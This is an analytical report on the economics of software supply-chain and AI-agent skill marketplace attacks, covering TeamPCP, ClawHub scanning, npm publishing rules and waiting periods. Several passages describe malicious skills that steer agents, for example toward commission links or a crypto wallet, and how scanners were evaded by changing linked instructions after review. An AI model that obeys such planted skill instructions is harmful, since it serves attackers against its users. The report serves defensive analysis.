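The stolen credentials lost value as their owners replaced them, so TeamPCP worked fast. Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* found that someone was testing keys from the Trivy theft within hours, using TruffleHog, a free tool that checks whether a key still works. Within about a day, the attackers were listing what the victims kept in their Amazon cloud accounts. They then copied source code, databases and more credentials. Wiz thinks the speed suggests the attackers were TeamPCP but can't rule out that other groups had received the keys.

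Most of TeamPCP's partners were in extortion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that TeamPCP made money from its credentials through ransomware and data-theft gangs. McCarthy's record lists Lapsus$, ShinyHunters and Vect as the groups TeamPCP gave access to. LiteLLM's users hold keys for many AI companies, and Google warns that the LiteLLM attack could have exposed many of those keys, but none of these partners mainly resells AI access.

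Extortion could earn more than selling stolen credentials in bulk. Investigators estimate that TeamPCP took about 500,000 credentials from more than 1,000 organisations. If each sold for 15 cents, the middle of Herley's range for infected machines, they would bring in $75,000. A single large company might pay more than that to keep its data private. The comparison is rough, because a cloud key is worth more than an infected PC, but selling in bulk would undervalue the few credentials that give access to a rich company's systems.

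Vect rents out ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand payment. It announced its partnership with TeamPCP in late March and promised a key to its service to every member of BreachForums, a criminal forum with more than 300,000 members. It also said that it had attacked 154 organisations and received "tens of successful payments" in two months, though it was recruiting at the time, which gave it a strong reason to exaggerate.

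The security firm Jumpsec found that Vect's program permanently destroyed any file larger than 128 kilobytes. A victim who knows this has no reason to pay for a decryption key, but might still pay to stop a leak. Vect denied the fault. TeamPCP said it had never used Vect's program and relied on its own, CipherForce. Sophos reports at least one confirmed Vect attack that used credentials from TeamPCP.

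CipherForce's income is just as hard to establish. Its website listed six victims in February, but Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, knew of no confirmed attack with the ransomware by 30 March. A gang can list a company after stealing its data without encrypting anything, or it can lie. Confirmed victims of the wider campaign include the AI company Mercor and the European Commission. The SANS Internet Storm Center treats Mercor's acknowledgment as proof that criminals were using the stolen credentials. Hartman reported in April that the Commission had lost cloud data through the Trivy attack.

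Stolen company data was often hard to sell. Lapsus$ offered 3 gigabytes that it said came from the drug company AstraZeneca, found no buyer, and released the archive for free. Hartman tracks the claim as part of the same campaign, and journalists at Cybernews judged parts of the archive consistent with real company data. After the GitHub break-in, TeamPCP asked for at least $50,000 for the code and said this was "not a ransom", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Confirms Breach of Internal Repositories Via Malicious VS Code Extension*. That is only an asking price, and it comes to about $13 for each of the 3,800 repositories.

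In May, soon after the code for its worm appeared online, TeamPCP offered $1,000 in the cryptocurrency Monero to whoever carried out the largest attack with it. Krebs reports that TeamPCP scored entrants by the downloads of the packages they compromised, and quotes the security company Dataminr as saying that the group also meant to buy any useful access the entrants obtained. The entrants did the work and took the risk, and TeamPCP paid only for results. The offer to buy access was probably the more important part, since the chalk attacker had shown how little downloads alone can earn.

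Giving away the worm also made it easier for others to compete. Criminals were already fighting over the same machines. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a different worm that removes TeamPCP's malware from infected cloud servers and then steals the credentials. SentinelOne suspects that a former TeamPCP member wrote it, because the worm's author seems to know the group's tools well.

In August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, alleging that they were principal participants in TeamPCP and received cryptocurrency for their work. One charge is dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more, presumably in Australian dollars (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). That amount is a legal threshold, so prosecutors may believe the real figure is much higher. The allegations have not yet gone to trial.

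Police said the attackers compromised more than 1,000 organisations and over 500,000 credentials. These figures are close to those security companies published in the spring, so they are probably not a separate count. ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), a transcript of the press conference, adds an estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars in repair costs. At $200 million, 1,000 organisations would have spent an average of $200,000 each, presumably mostly on finding out what the attackers had touched and replacing every key. If TeamPCP made $1 million, ten times the threshold in the charge, its victims would have spent $200 on repairs for every dollar it earned.

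## What marketplace checks do to an attacker's costs

Most of TeamPCP's malicious releases lasted only a few hours, partly because many researchers watch npm and PyPI. In January 2026 few people were watching ClawHub, and anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. ClawHub began scanning skills in February, days after the ClawHavoc uploads. This change is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of marketplace checks.

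### ClawHub before and after the scans

The first scans came from VirusTotal. Underhill (2026) reported on them on 9 February in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each new skill into one file and looks up its fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no verdict yet, it analyses the whole skill, and a Gemini model summarises what the instructions and scripts would do. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw said from the start that the scans would miss some attacks written in plain language and flag some legitimate skills.

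ClawHub also runs ClawScan, in which a language model compares a skill's instructions with its listing. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026), a ClawScan report on a skill for designing web pages, rates the skill "suspicious" with medium confidence. The skill's instructions could lead the agent to install packages or ask for a key that the listing didn't mention.

Malicious skills then became a much smaller share of the marketplace. Koi found 12% on 1 February, while Etteib and colleagues later confirmed 48 malicious skills among 30,228 from ClawHub, or 0.16%. Their stricter standard is unlikely to explain a 75-fold gap. The scans may still explain little of the fall. Koi's 341 malicious skills would have been only 1.1% of a marketplace with 30,228 listings, so growth alone accounts for much of it. Two accounts had also published 81% of the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected,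 so deleting their uploads would have accounted for most of the remaining fall.

A comparison of two marketplaces doesn't settle whether their rules reduce malicious listings. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 listings in July and August and found signs of malicious intent in 3.6% of those on ClawHub and 6.6% of those on skillsmp. About a third of the suspect listings were hacking tools, which may not threaten the person who installs them. The researchers don't attribute the difference to either marketplace's rules, partly because ClawHub's rate was 6.3% before they enlarged their sample.

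Attackers adapted to the VirusTotal scans almost at once by moving their malware to the imitation OpenClaw website that OpenSourceMalware described. The change required one web page, but it made about 40 skills depend on that page. By 9 February, Vercel, the site's host, had taken it offline, and the skills could no longer download the malware.

Unit 42 examined ClawHub from February to May and reported five malicious skills that the checks had not blocked. Two were the TradingView skills that reused ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite. ClawHub's scans passed one and gave no verdict on the other, so ClawHub evidently wasn't comparing new uploads with the ones it had already deleted. The third was omnicogg, with its 22 megabytes of filler. Few legitimate skills need a text file that size, so ClawHub could refuse such files with almost no effect on anyone else.

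The remaining two skills contained no malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers, but had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and always recommend them through links that paid the publisher a commission. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price, before the agents got any and before the public launch. Unit 42 gives no figures for victims or income. Neither scheme needs a rented infostealer or a buyer for stolen data, so the fixed cost *F* is close to zero. Better malware scanning may push some criminals towards schemes like these, though two skills are weak evidence of a trend.

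Unit 42 found five malicious skills that got through the scans, but it doesn't say how many skills it examined, so we can't calculate a miss rate. More than five certainly got through. Etteib and colleagues collected 30,228 skills from ClawHub, and 48 of them were malicious. They must have collected them after the scans began, because ClawHub had only about 10,700 listings in mid-February. Some of the 48 may have carried a warning.

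### What a scan costs and what it catches

Scanning a whole marketplace is cheap. Etteib and colleagues first run each skill through a very small language model and measure which passages draw most of its attention, because, they reason, an agent can obey a malicious instruction only if the instruction attracts attention. A larger model then judges whether any of the top five passages is malicious. For 134,934 skills, the larger model's input cost about $34, or roughly a fortieth of a cent per skill, compared with $76 for having it read every skill in full.

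A marketplace could easily afford either check, but human review costs far more. Two researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and couldn't agree on 121 of them. If each spent ten minutes per skill at $50 an hour (both guesses), the review cost about $6,000.

The cheap method also caught more malicious skills. It flagged 109 of the 131 that the reviewers confirmed, while the same model reading the full text flagged 81. The difference came from skills whose purpose was hidden behind pages of ordinary documentation.

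Etteib and colleagues also compared their detector with two existing scanners on a reviewed sample of 65 malicious and 13 harmless skills. Theirs caught 62 of the malicious skills (95%), SkillSpector caught 13 (20%) and Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 10 (15%). The sample is small, and it favours the new detector because it includes only skills that the researchers' own methods had flagged. The detector also flagged 7 of the 13 harmless skills, though the same selection makes false alarms look worse. In a separate laboratory test, with malicious instructions planted in 21 of 141 skills, it caught 11 of the 21 and raised no false alarms. At that strict setting, about half is probably a better estimate of its catch rate than 95%.

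Guo and colleagues' larger comparison covers 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they treated as harmless. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves, so the table also shows results for just the 703 that criminals published. Sentry, one of the companies in the table, makes error-monitoring software.

| Detector | Caught, all malicious skills | Caught, 703 real ones | Harmless skills flagged |
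|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 98.4% | not given | 937 (23%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 (37%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 (16%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 (2%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 (0.1%) |

Suppose a marketplace has 65,000 skills and 217 of them, or one in 300, are malicious. Sentry's scanner would catch about 213 of the malicious skills, but it would also flag about 15,000 honest ones, or 71 for every malicious one, so no marketplace could delete skills on that evidence. VirusTotal would flag about 65 honest skills. It would catch 190 of the malicious ones if they resembled the real sample, but only 47 if they resembled the full benchmark.

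Guo and colleagues' test probably overstates both how well VirusTotal detects malicious skills and how rarely it flags harmless ones. Companies had already exposed the malicious skills in the test, whereas no antivirus engine had flagged hightower6eu's finance skill on 2 February, when detection would have mattered. The harmless skills had passed ClawHub's screening, much of which VirusTotal does itself, so VirusTotal had little opportunity to flag them.

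Most attackers evidently haven't yet had to spend anything on concealing malicious skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) counts 6,637 of the 35,878 skills submitted to the service as malicious. Of those 6,637, 62% contain no malicious code, only written instructions, and just 90 (1.4%) conceal anything from a person who opens the files.

Attackers could get past marketplace scanners cheaply. In the invented campaign from the first section, an attacker with 300 listings breaks even after 5.5 days. If a scanner blocked a random 20% of uploads, the attacker could upload 375 listings instead, pay $75 more and break even three hours later. If it blocked 95%, the attacker would need 6,000 uploads and 15 days to break even. But near-identical copies pass or fail together, so the attacker needs to find only one version that passes. Trail of Bits'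 *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that the security firm got four test skills past marketplace scanners, and that it devised and built three of them in less than an hour. At $50 an hour, that work would delay break-even by less than two hours.

An upload scan adds a small amount to the fixed cost *F* and almost nothing to *c*, the cost of each listing. Daily re-scans are more useful because, when the scanner improves, they catch all the copies on the same day. An attacker who wants to avoid that has to make each copy different.

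### Instructions that change after the check

Re-scanning doesn't help if the malicious part was never in the skill. In June 2026 the security startup AIR published a test of a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design web pages with Google's tool Stitch. The skill sent the agent to an outside page, controlled by AIR, for setup instructions. According to The Hacker News (2026), the link at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

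AIR says every scanner it tried rated the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those built into skills.sh. It also got the skill into a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars. Users saw that star count, though it was for the whole collection and was not evidence about any one skill. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, and says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts.

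AIR is the only source for the 26,000 figure, and its June report promoted a managed marketplace for skills. The company formally launched on 1 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026). The method has better support. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill's file and its publication history on GitHub and found no malicious line in the file, which was still public on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. Three weeks before that report, Trail of Bits had independently shown that the scanners check a fixed package.

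AIR says it prepared the skill in under an hour. The published accounts don't include the price of the advertising. If it was $2,000, the advertising cost about 8 cents per agent, or 77 cents if the true number of agents was a tenth of what AIR claims. A criminal could still profit at 77 cents per agent if one agent in 50 gave access to something worth $40.

A marketplace could fetch the linked pages too and compare them from day to day. This would catch a careless attacker, but whoever controls a page can show a scanner one version and an agent another. A stricter rule would require skills to contain all their instructions and code, as Google now requires of Chrome extensions. Most honest skills that rely on other software would need rewriting. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of their 6,309 listings declared a dependency, and 2,830 of those had at least one without a fixed version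 number. Requiring fixed version numbers would be milder, and much of the work of adding them could probably be automated.

Checking for undeclared behaviour, as ClawScan did with Brand Frontend, flags too many skills. Skills can list the tools they expect to use, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read did so. On ClawHub, 88% of the lists were incomplete. It is therefore normal for a skill to do more than it declares, and a warning about this doesn't help users tell a thief from a careless author.

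### Fees and limits on accounts

Attackers can't get past a fee by rewording a skill, as they can with a scan. The effect of a fee depends on what the marketplace charges for. The 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues studied came from 50 accounts, so a $5 fee per account would have cost the attackers $250, or about 36 cents a skill. The two biggest accounts published 569 of the skills and would have paid an average of 1.8 cents for each, while the other 48 would have paid an average of $1.79.

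A $5 fee per listing would have cost hightower6eu $1,770 for its 354 skills. Its outlay for the month was roughly $500 to $1,100, so the fee would have multiplied it by between 2.6 and 4.5. For most honest publishers the two fees would be about the same, because the median publisher in Pandey and colleagues' sample had a single listing. (Some of them probably had other listings that the sample missed.)

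Even a $5 fee would put off some people who share a skill for free, but a refundable deposit would deter fewer of them. If ClawHub held $20 for each listing and returned it after 90 clean days, hightower6eu would have had $7,080 at stake across 354 listings, while an honest hobbyist would get the $20 back. The criminal forum exploit.in already uses such deposits. An attacker could pay with a stolen card, but 354 payments in a week would give the card's owner and the bank several chances to notice. Neither a fee nor a deposit would work on sites that crawl GitHub for listings.

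A fee could also pay for human review. Guo and colleagues, citing Snyk, report that daily submissions on major platforms rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. Spending ten minutes on each of 500 skills would take 83 hours a day, or about ten full-time reviewers. At $50 an hour, that is a little over $8 a skill, so a $5 fee would cover six minutes. But human review doesn't guarantee safety, as AIR's skill got into the GitHub collection after a few days' wait.

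Limits on new accounts burden honest publishers less than fees do. Only 19 of the 2,392 publishers in Pandey and colleagues' sample had more than 20 listings, so a cap of 20 per new account would affect under 1% of them. The operators of the two biggest malicious accounts would have needed 29 accounts to post as many listings. Exempting older accounts would make them worth stealing. The TrojanPony attackers used a stolen GitHub token to plant malware in 20 established projects, and a limit that exempted older accounts would not have stopped them.

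Requiring identity documents would mainly raise an attacker's risk of arrest, which the profit model leaves out. It would not stop attacks from hijacked accounts, because their real owners have already passed the check.

### Updates, linked accounts and removal

The table shows how several measures would affect the same invented campaign, which spends $3,300 on 300 listings and takes in $600 a day. The $5 that the attacker pays for an old account is a guess.

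| Measure | Effect on the campaign | Which honest publishers pay |
|---|---|---|
| $5 fee per account | Breaks even 12 minutes later | All of them, once |
| No more than 20 listings per account | Breaks even 3 hours later | Under 1% |
| $5 fee per listing | Breaks even 2.5 days later | All of them, for each skill |
| Delete one account's 30 listings on day four | Breaks even about 4 hours later | None, if the verdict is right |
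| Delete all 300 linked listings on day four | Loses $900 | Any linked by mistake |
| Delete all 300 after one day | Loses $2,700 | Any linked by mistake |

Banning all linked accounts is much more effective than banning one because the attacker loses every listing at once, as with a server shutdown. The links are often easy to find. For example, the 40 skills that pointed to the imitation OpenClaw site came from two accounts, and a search for the site's address would have found both. To avoid detection by such searches, attackers would have to pay for a separate site for each account.

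Removal speed has been the weaker part of ClawHub's checks. Some skills came down quickly, and VentureBeat reports that only eight of the 76 malicious skills Snyk confirmed were still available when Snyk published its audit in February. But omnicogg stayed up for at least six weeks after it was publicly exposed, more than seven times as long as the hypothetical campaign needs to break even. ClawHub could have removed it sooner by acting on the public report, without a better scanner.

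Reviewing updates matters most against attackers who wait before adding malicious code, as the one who cloned Paperclip did. A marketplace that compares each new version with the last could hold back any update that adds a command to download and run a program. The reviewer would have to read only a few lines, but could still approve a bad update, as happened in the Cyberhaven case. This check also fails against AIR's method, because the skill itself never changes.

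All of these measures will sometimes penalize honest publishers. Pandey and colleagues scanned 89 listings again and got the same verdict 84% of the time, so a borderline listing could gain or lose a warning without any change to its content. Trail of Bits points out that Anthropic's official skills for Office files include a script that does something highly suspicious, apparently to work around the limits of a sandbox. Reviewers might not trust a less famous publisher who included a similar script.

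A marketplace can reduce the harm to honest publishers by suspending suspect listings before it deletes them. If it handled appeals promptly, an honest publisher would lose only a day or two of installs. An attacker loses the installs whether the listing is suspended or deleted, and can hardly appeal without drawing attention to their other accounts. OpenClaw gives publishers an email address for appeals but doesn't promise to answer by a deadline.

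## Short-lived credentials and waiting periods for new releases

Some malware will get past any marketplace's checks, so other defenses try to limit what attackers earn from it. Credentials that expire quickly lower *v*, the value of each theft. Most malicious releases are available for only a few hours. A waiting period, under which software ignores a new release until it has been public for some days, lowers *r*, the installs per day, during those hours.

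### npm's new publishing rules

After the Shai-Hulud worm spread through stolen publishing tokens in September 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, announced stricter rules. According to Decipher's *GitHub Aims to Improve npm Security After Malware Campaigns* (2025), the main ones are a second factor for anyone publishing from their own machine, tokens that expire after seven days, and wider use of trusted publishing.

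A seven-day limit makes working tokens rarer, but it doesn't protect a token made that morning, because a worm uses a token within seconds of finding it. If a developer publishes once a month and makes a new token each time, a thief would find a working token on that machine 7 days in 30, whereas a permanent token would always work. For the invented worm from the npm section, that would cut new infections per package from 6 to 1.4.

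Trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025, removes the need for a stored publishing token. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and automated release job may publish the package. When that job runs, GitHub gives it a signed proof of identity, which npm exchanges for a publishing right that expires within minutes (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). An infostealer on the maintainer's laptop therefore finds no publishing token to copy. npm also attaches a signed record, called provenance, that names the repository and job behind the release.

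Maintainers supported the plan but worried about its effect on their automated release jobs and about the work of managing tokens, according to *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025). GitHub added more protections in 2026. Since May, maintainers have been able to choose staged publishing, in which npm holds each upload until a person approves it with a second factor. Since June, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. Version 12 of the npm program also stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows it.

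### How attackers still got in

The attacks continued. StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems, counted 6 attacks on trusted packages and developer tools from August 2025 to January 2026 and 50 in the following six and a half months. The increase is weak evidence that npm's rules failed, because the count includes attacks on other registries, GitHub and editor add-ons. A few groups using worms also account for much of the rise, and nobody counts the attacks that the rules prevented.

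Axios, a package with more than 100 million downloads a week, had already used trusted publishing when it was hijacked on 31 March 2026. The older publishing route was still open, so the attacker took over the lead maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions directly. The attacker had also changed the account's email address, so the 72-hour freeze might have stopped the attack if npm had introduced it three months earlier. Later attackers can avoid the freeze by leaving the email address unchanged.

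In May, an attacker got into TanStack's release job. The project had an automated check that ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own rights. According to *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), by SLSA, the group behind a standard for secure building, the attacker proposed a change whose code planted poisoned files in a cache of downloaded packages that the project's jobs shared. When the real release job later loaded those files, the attacker's code read the job's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all with valid provenance.

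Both release jobs failed because a test detected a problem, but the packages were already public. SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack instead learned of it from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026). SLSA's stricter level would have blocked this route, because it requires build systems to isolate each job's cache from other jobs and to keep signing keys out of the job's reach. In June GitHub stopped less trusted jobs from changing the shared cache.

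In September, someone with access to the GitHub account behind dforge-mcp, an MCP server package, changed three lines so that any change to the main code started the release job. They then let the job publish without approval. The attacker needed no npm password because anyone who could change the main code could now publish the package. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports that the malicious version was the package's latest for just under 36 minutes. npm's block on installation scripts would not have stopped the malware, because it ran when a user started the server.

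Trusted publishing also had a flaw. Until a project's first release through the system, npm identified its repository by name rather than by its permanent ID number. If the owner renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could register the old name and publish the package. The security company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. Registering a name is free, so an attacker could have reached those packages' users at almost no cost. Bloom does not know whether any criminal did this. Since October, GitHub has cancelled any configuration that produces no successful release within 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

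Hijacked release jobs still account for a small share of malicious package releases. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, examined npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 4,229 malicious versions of previously legitimate packages. Attackers had published 119 of them, or 2.8%, through the project's own trusted publisher. That share may grow, since trusted publishing was available for only the last 14 months of the period.

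### The evidence for waiting

With a waiting period, the program that installs packages picks the newest version that has been out for a minimum time. The security engineer William Woodruff made the best-known case for this in November 2025, after looking at ten prominent attacks from the previous two years. Eight had lasted less than a week before being caught, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports Woodruff's estimate that waiting seven days would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%.

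Ten hand-picked attacks are a small sample, but Santos-Grueiro's later measurement supports the estimate. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and put 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41. A three-day wait would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day wait, because those 40 were all removed within two and a half days. The remaining release has no known removal time.

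A study of documented attacks leaves out undiscovered ones, which are the most likely to outlast a waiting period. The figures are good evidence that waiting defeats the fast attacks of the past few years, but much weaker evidence about attackers who plan around it.

Waiting also stops more attacks than checking how a release was published. The package manager pnpm, an alternative to the npm program, can refuse a release with weaker provenance than an earlier one. This rule flagged 17 of the same 41 releases, and Santos-Grueiro thinks the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding provenance. The rule also blocked the latest versions of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. Most of the failures among popular packages came from one security fix, semver 6.3.1, which its maintainer had published by hand.

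Few projects adopted a waiting period while it was optional. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. By the end of April 2026, only 135 (9%) had turned on its waiting period, mostly for seven days. In July GitHub made a three-day wait the default, which probably led more projects to wait than all the earlier advice had. But Dependabot controls only the updates it proposes. Someone who installs a package by command needs a separate setting in the package manager, and Nesbitt found at least ten different names for it.

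By default, version 11 of pnpm waits until a release is one day old before installing it, but it accepts a newer release if no older one fits the request. It enforces the waiting period strictly only when the user sets the period explicitly.

Waiting periods, like faster removal, work better against a worm than against a single hijacked package. The table continues the example of the invented worm and assumes that npm takes four hours to remove each infected package.

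| Defense | New infections per package | Infected packages after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1,555 |
| Half of installers wait a day | 3 | 121 |
| Tokens last 7 days in 30 | 1.4 | 11 |
| Both | 0.7 | 3 |

Neither defense stops this worm alone, but together they push each package below one new infection, and the worm dies out.

### Who installs first?

One objection to waiting periods is that if everyone waited a week to install a new release, nobody would notice malware in it until the week had passed. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first. Woodruff replies that they rely on security companies, which scan new releases to win customers and can find malware without a victim.

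There is good evidence for Woodruff's reply. GitHub scans every version published on npm, and hundreds of new packages a day contain malicious code. StepSecurity says its software flagged the malicious axios release. But scanners don't find everything first. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an infection with the malicious LiteLLM release that came to light because the machine was under unusual load. If everyone waited, malware that is hard for scanners to detect would probably survive longer than it does now.

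People who wait also help those who don't, by reducing what an attack can earn. As an example with invented dollar figures, suppose that hijacking a package costs $100 and that the malicious version earns $50 an hour for the median 3.1 hours it stays up. The attacker makes a profit of $55. If half of the installers wait a day, income halves and the attacker loses $22.50. An attacker who expects this loss may not attack at all.

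Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners could examine the release in the meantime, and a notice would alert maintainers to a release they hadn't made. This would cut *r* to zero for everybody, without users having to find the right setting. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks instant publishing is hard to take away now that developers are used to it. Staged publishing gives some of the same protection to projects that choose it.

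### Patient attackers and late fixes

An attacker can publish malware that stays inactive until the waiting period is over. For someone who rents an infostealer at $250 a month, waiting a week costs only about $58. The bigger risk for the attacker is losing the release before it earns anything. At most one of the 41 releases that Santos-Grueiro studied would have lasted a week, although dormant malware gives researchers less to notice.

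Some attackers are patient. The backdoor in the compression tool XZ, one of Woodruff's ten cases, was publicly available for about five weeks in 2024. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. They average 5,000 downloads each, far fewer than axios. Slow attacks often have smaller audiences, because the owner of a popular package is likely to notice a release they didn't make. There are exceptions, such as the malicious package indexed-btree, which had millions of recorded downloads, according to *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (The Hacker News, 2026).

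A waiting period doesn't help when attackers change an old version. In the Trivy attack, TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on so that they pointed to malicious code. Because the version numbers were old, it would have let them through. Users can protect themselves by recording the fingerprint of the code they rely on, because the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the code.

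The most serious objection to waiting periods is that they delay security fixes as well as malware. In *Dependency cooldown considered harmful*, alexsavio simulated the trade-off and concluded that an eight-day wait is worthwhile only if a malicious release does about 12,000 times as much harm as a flaw left unpatched. By that ratio, preventing a loss like Trust Wallet's $8.5 million would justify the wait only if a late fix cost less than about $700 on average. The problem is getting worse because attackers can use a language model to identify the flaw that a published fix repairs and to help write an attack on people who haven't installed it.

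The simulation assumes that every release waits, including fixes. Dependabot exempts security updates from its three-day wait, which removes most of the drawback of waiting. An attacker could try to pass malware off as a security fix, but would need to get it listed as one, and security notices tend to attract attention.

An exemption from the waiting period works only once somebody has announced the flaw. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that, in Java projects, fixes sometimes come out before the announcement, but most projects don't adopt them that early. They adopt the fix during routine updates, and most of the delay passes before anyone proposes the change. A waiting period of a few days adds to that delay, but updating faster after an announcement would save much more time than removing the wait.

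Coding agents strengthen the case for waiting because they install so many packages. Bloom estimates that agents on a developer's machine install close to 350 packages a month, not counting those packages' dependencies. In the LiteLLM infection that GitGuardian helped investigate, an agent updated a project's packages on its own initiative and fetched the malicious version. A machine-wide waiting period would have applied to the agent too, as long as the agent couldn't change the setting.

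A waiting period for new releases would also cover one gap in the marketplace scans. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script requests the latest version of a package. The attacker publishes a malicious version after the review, so the reviewer has no malware to find. The waiting period would give scanners a few days to examine the new version before the agent runs it. A marketplace could close the gap entirely by requiring fixed version numbers.

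### Cookies that only work on one computer

Browsers have also tried to make infostealers less useful. On Windows, Chrome used to protect saved cookies with a feature that would decrypt them for any program the user ran, including an infostealer. In July 2024 Google added app-bound encryption, in which a separate service with higher system rights releases the decryption key only to Chrome. An infostealer now has to get administrator rights or insert its own code into Chrome, and security software is more likely to notice either.

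By late September 2024, about two months later, the developers of Lumma, Vidar, StealC and several other infostealers were advertising ways around it. None has published what the work cost, but renting out malware spreads the cost over many customers. As a guess, suppose the work took two programmers a month at $5,000 each, and the developer had 200 customers paying $250 a month. Six days of rent would cover it. The renter's fixed cost *F* would not change unless the developer raised the price.

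App-bound encryption probably had a more lasting effect on *s*, the share of infections that yield something to sell, because the new methods of getting around it fail on some machines and trigger security alerts on others. It didn't end the trade, and Anthropic listed Vidar, Lumma and StealC among the malware behind the Claude session thefts of August 2026.

Device-bound sessions instead make a stolen cookie less valuable. When the user logs in, the browser creates a secret key inside the computer's security chip, which is designed never to release it. The website then issues cookies that last only minutes, and the browser must use the key to prove that it is still on the same machine to get a new one. A thief can still copy a cookie, but it will probably have expired before anyone buys the log. Google began testing this in 2024 and has since brought it to Chrome on Windows.

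A criminal could still use the account from the infected computer while the malware is running. That access is much harder to sell, because each buyer needs a live connection to the victim's machine and the income ends when the victim turns the machine off. The protection would therefore lower *v*, and infostealer developers could not solve the problem with a single fix for all their customers. But every website has to add support, and the protection covers only the browser. Agents that run outside the browser keep their own login tokens, and crypto wallets and API keys are as exposed as before.

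### Protecting an agent's keys

The aim for agents, as for npm, is to leave little worth stealing on the machine. The table shows which term of the profit model each measure lowers and what the attacker can still do.

| Measure | Term | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A key limited to one task | *v* | Misuse that task |
| Keys stored outside the agent's reach | *s* | Give the agent orders while it runs |
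| A spending limit | *v* | Steal small amounts from many people |
| Isolation from the user's own files | *s* | Take whatever the agent has been given |
| Access only to approved network addresses | *s* | Send data through an approved site |

Limiting a key's permissions helps most where one permission leads to another. The GHAPPIER attacker could publish dforge-mcp just by changing its main code. If a coding agent's GitHub key only lets it propose changes for a person to approve, a thief who copies the key can only propose changes too.

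Keeping keys away from the agent takes more work. The agent sends its request, without a key, to a separate program that adds the key and passes the request on. A malicious skill that searches the usual folders finds no keys, and whoever controls the agent loses access when the session ends. The separate program has to run somewhere the agent's scripts can't reach. In the TanStack attack, the release job used only a temporary password, but the attacker's code ran on the same machine and read it from memory.

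Spending limits cap what a thief can take from a model account or a payment agent, but they don't protect data. The $50 limit on purchases without confirmation, mentioned earlier, is one example.

Isolation would have defeated most ClawHavoc infections, because a sandbox that contains only the current project holds nothing the infostealer was looking for. Sandboxes have security flaws too. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) found that the makers of three common isolation tools, runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, almost always released a fix on the same day they announced a flaw. For users, it matters more when the company running the sandbox installs the fix.

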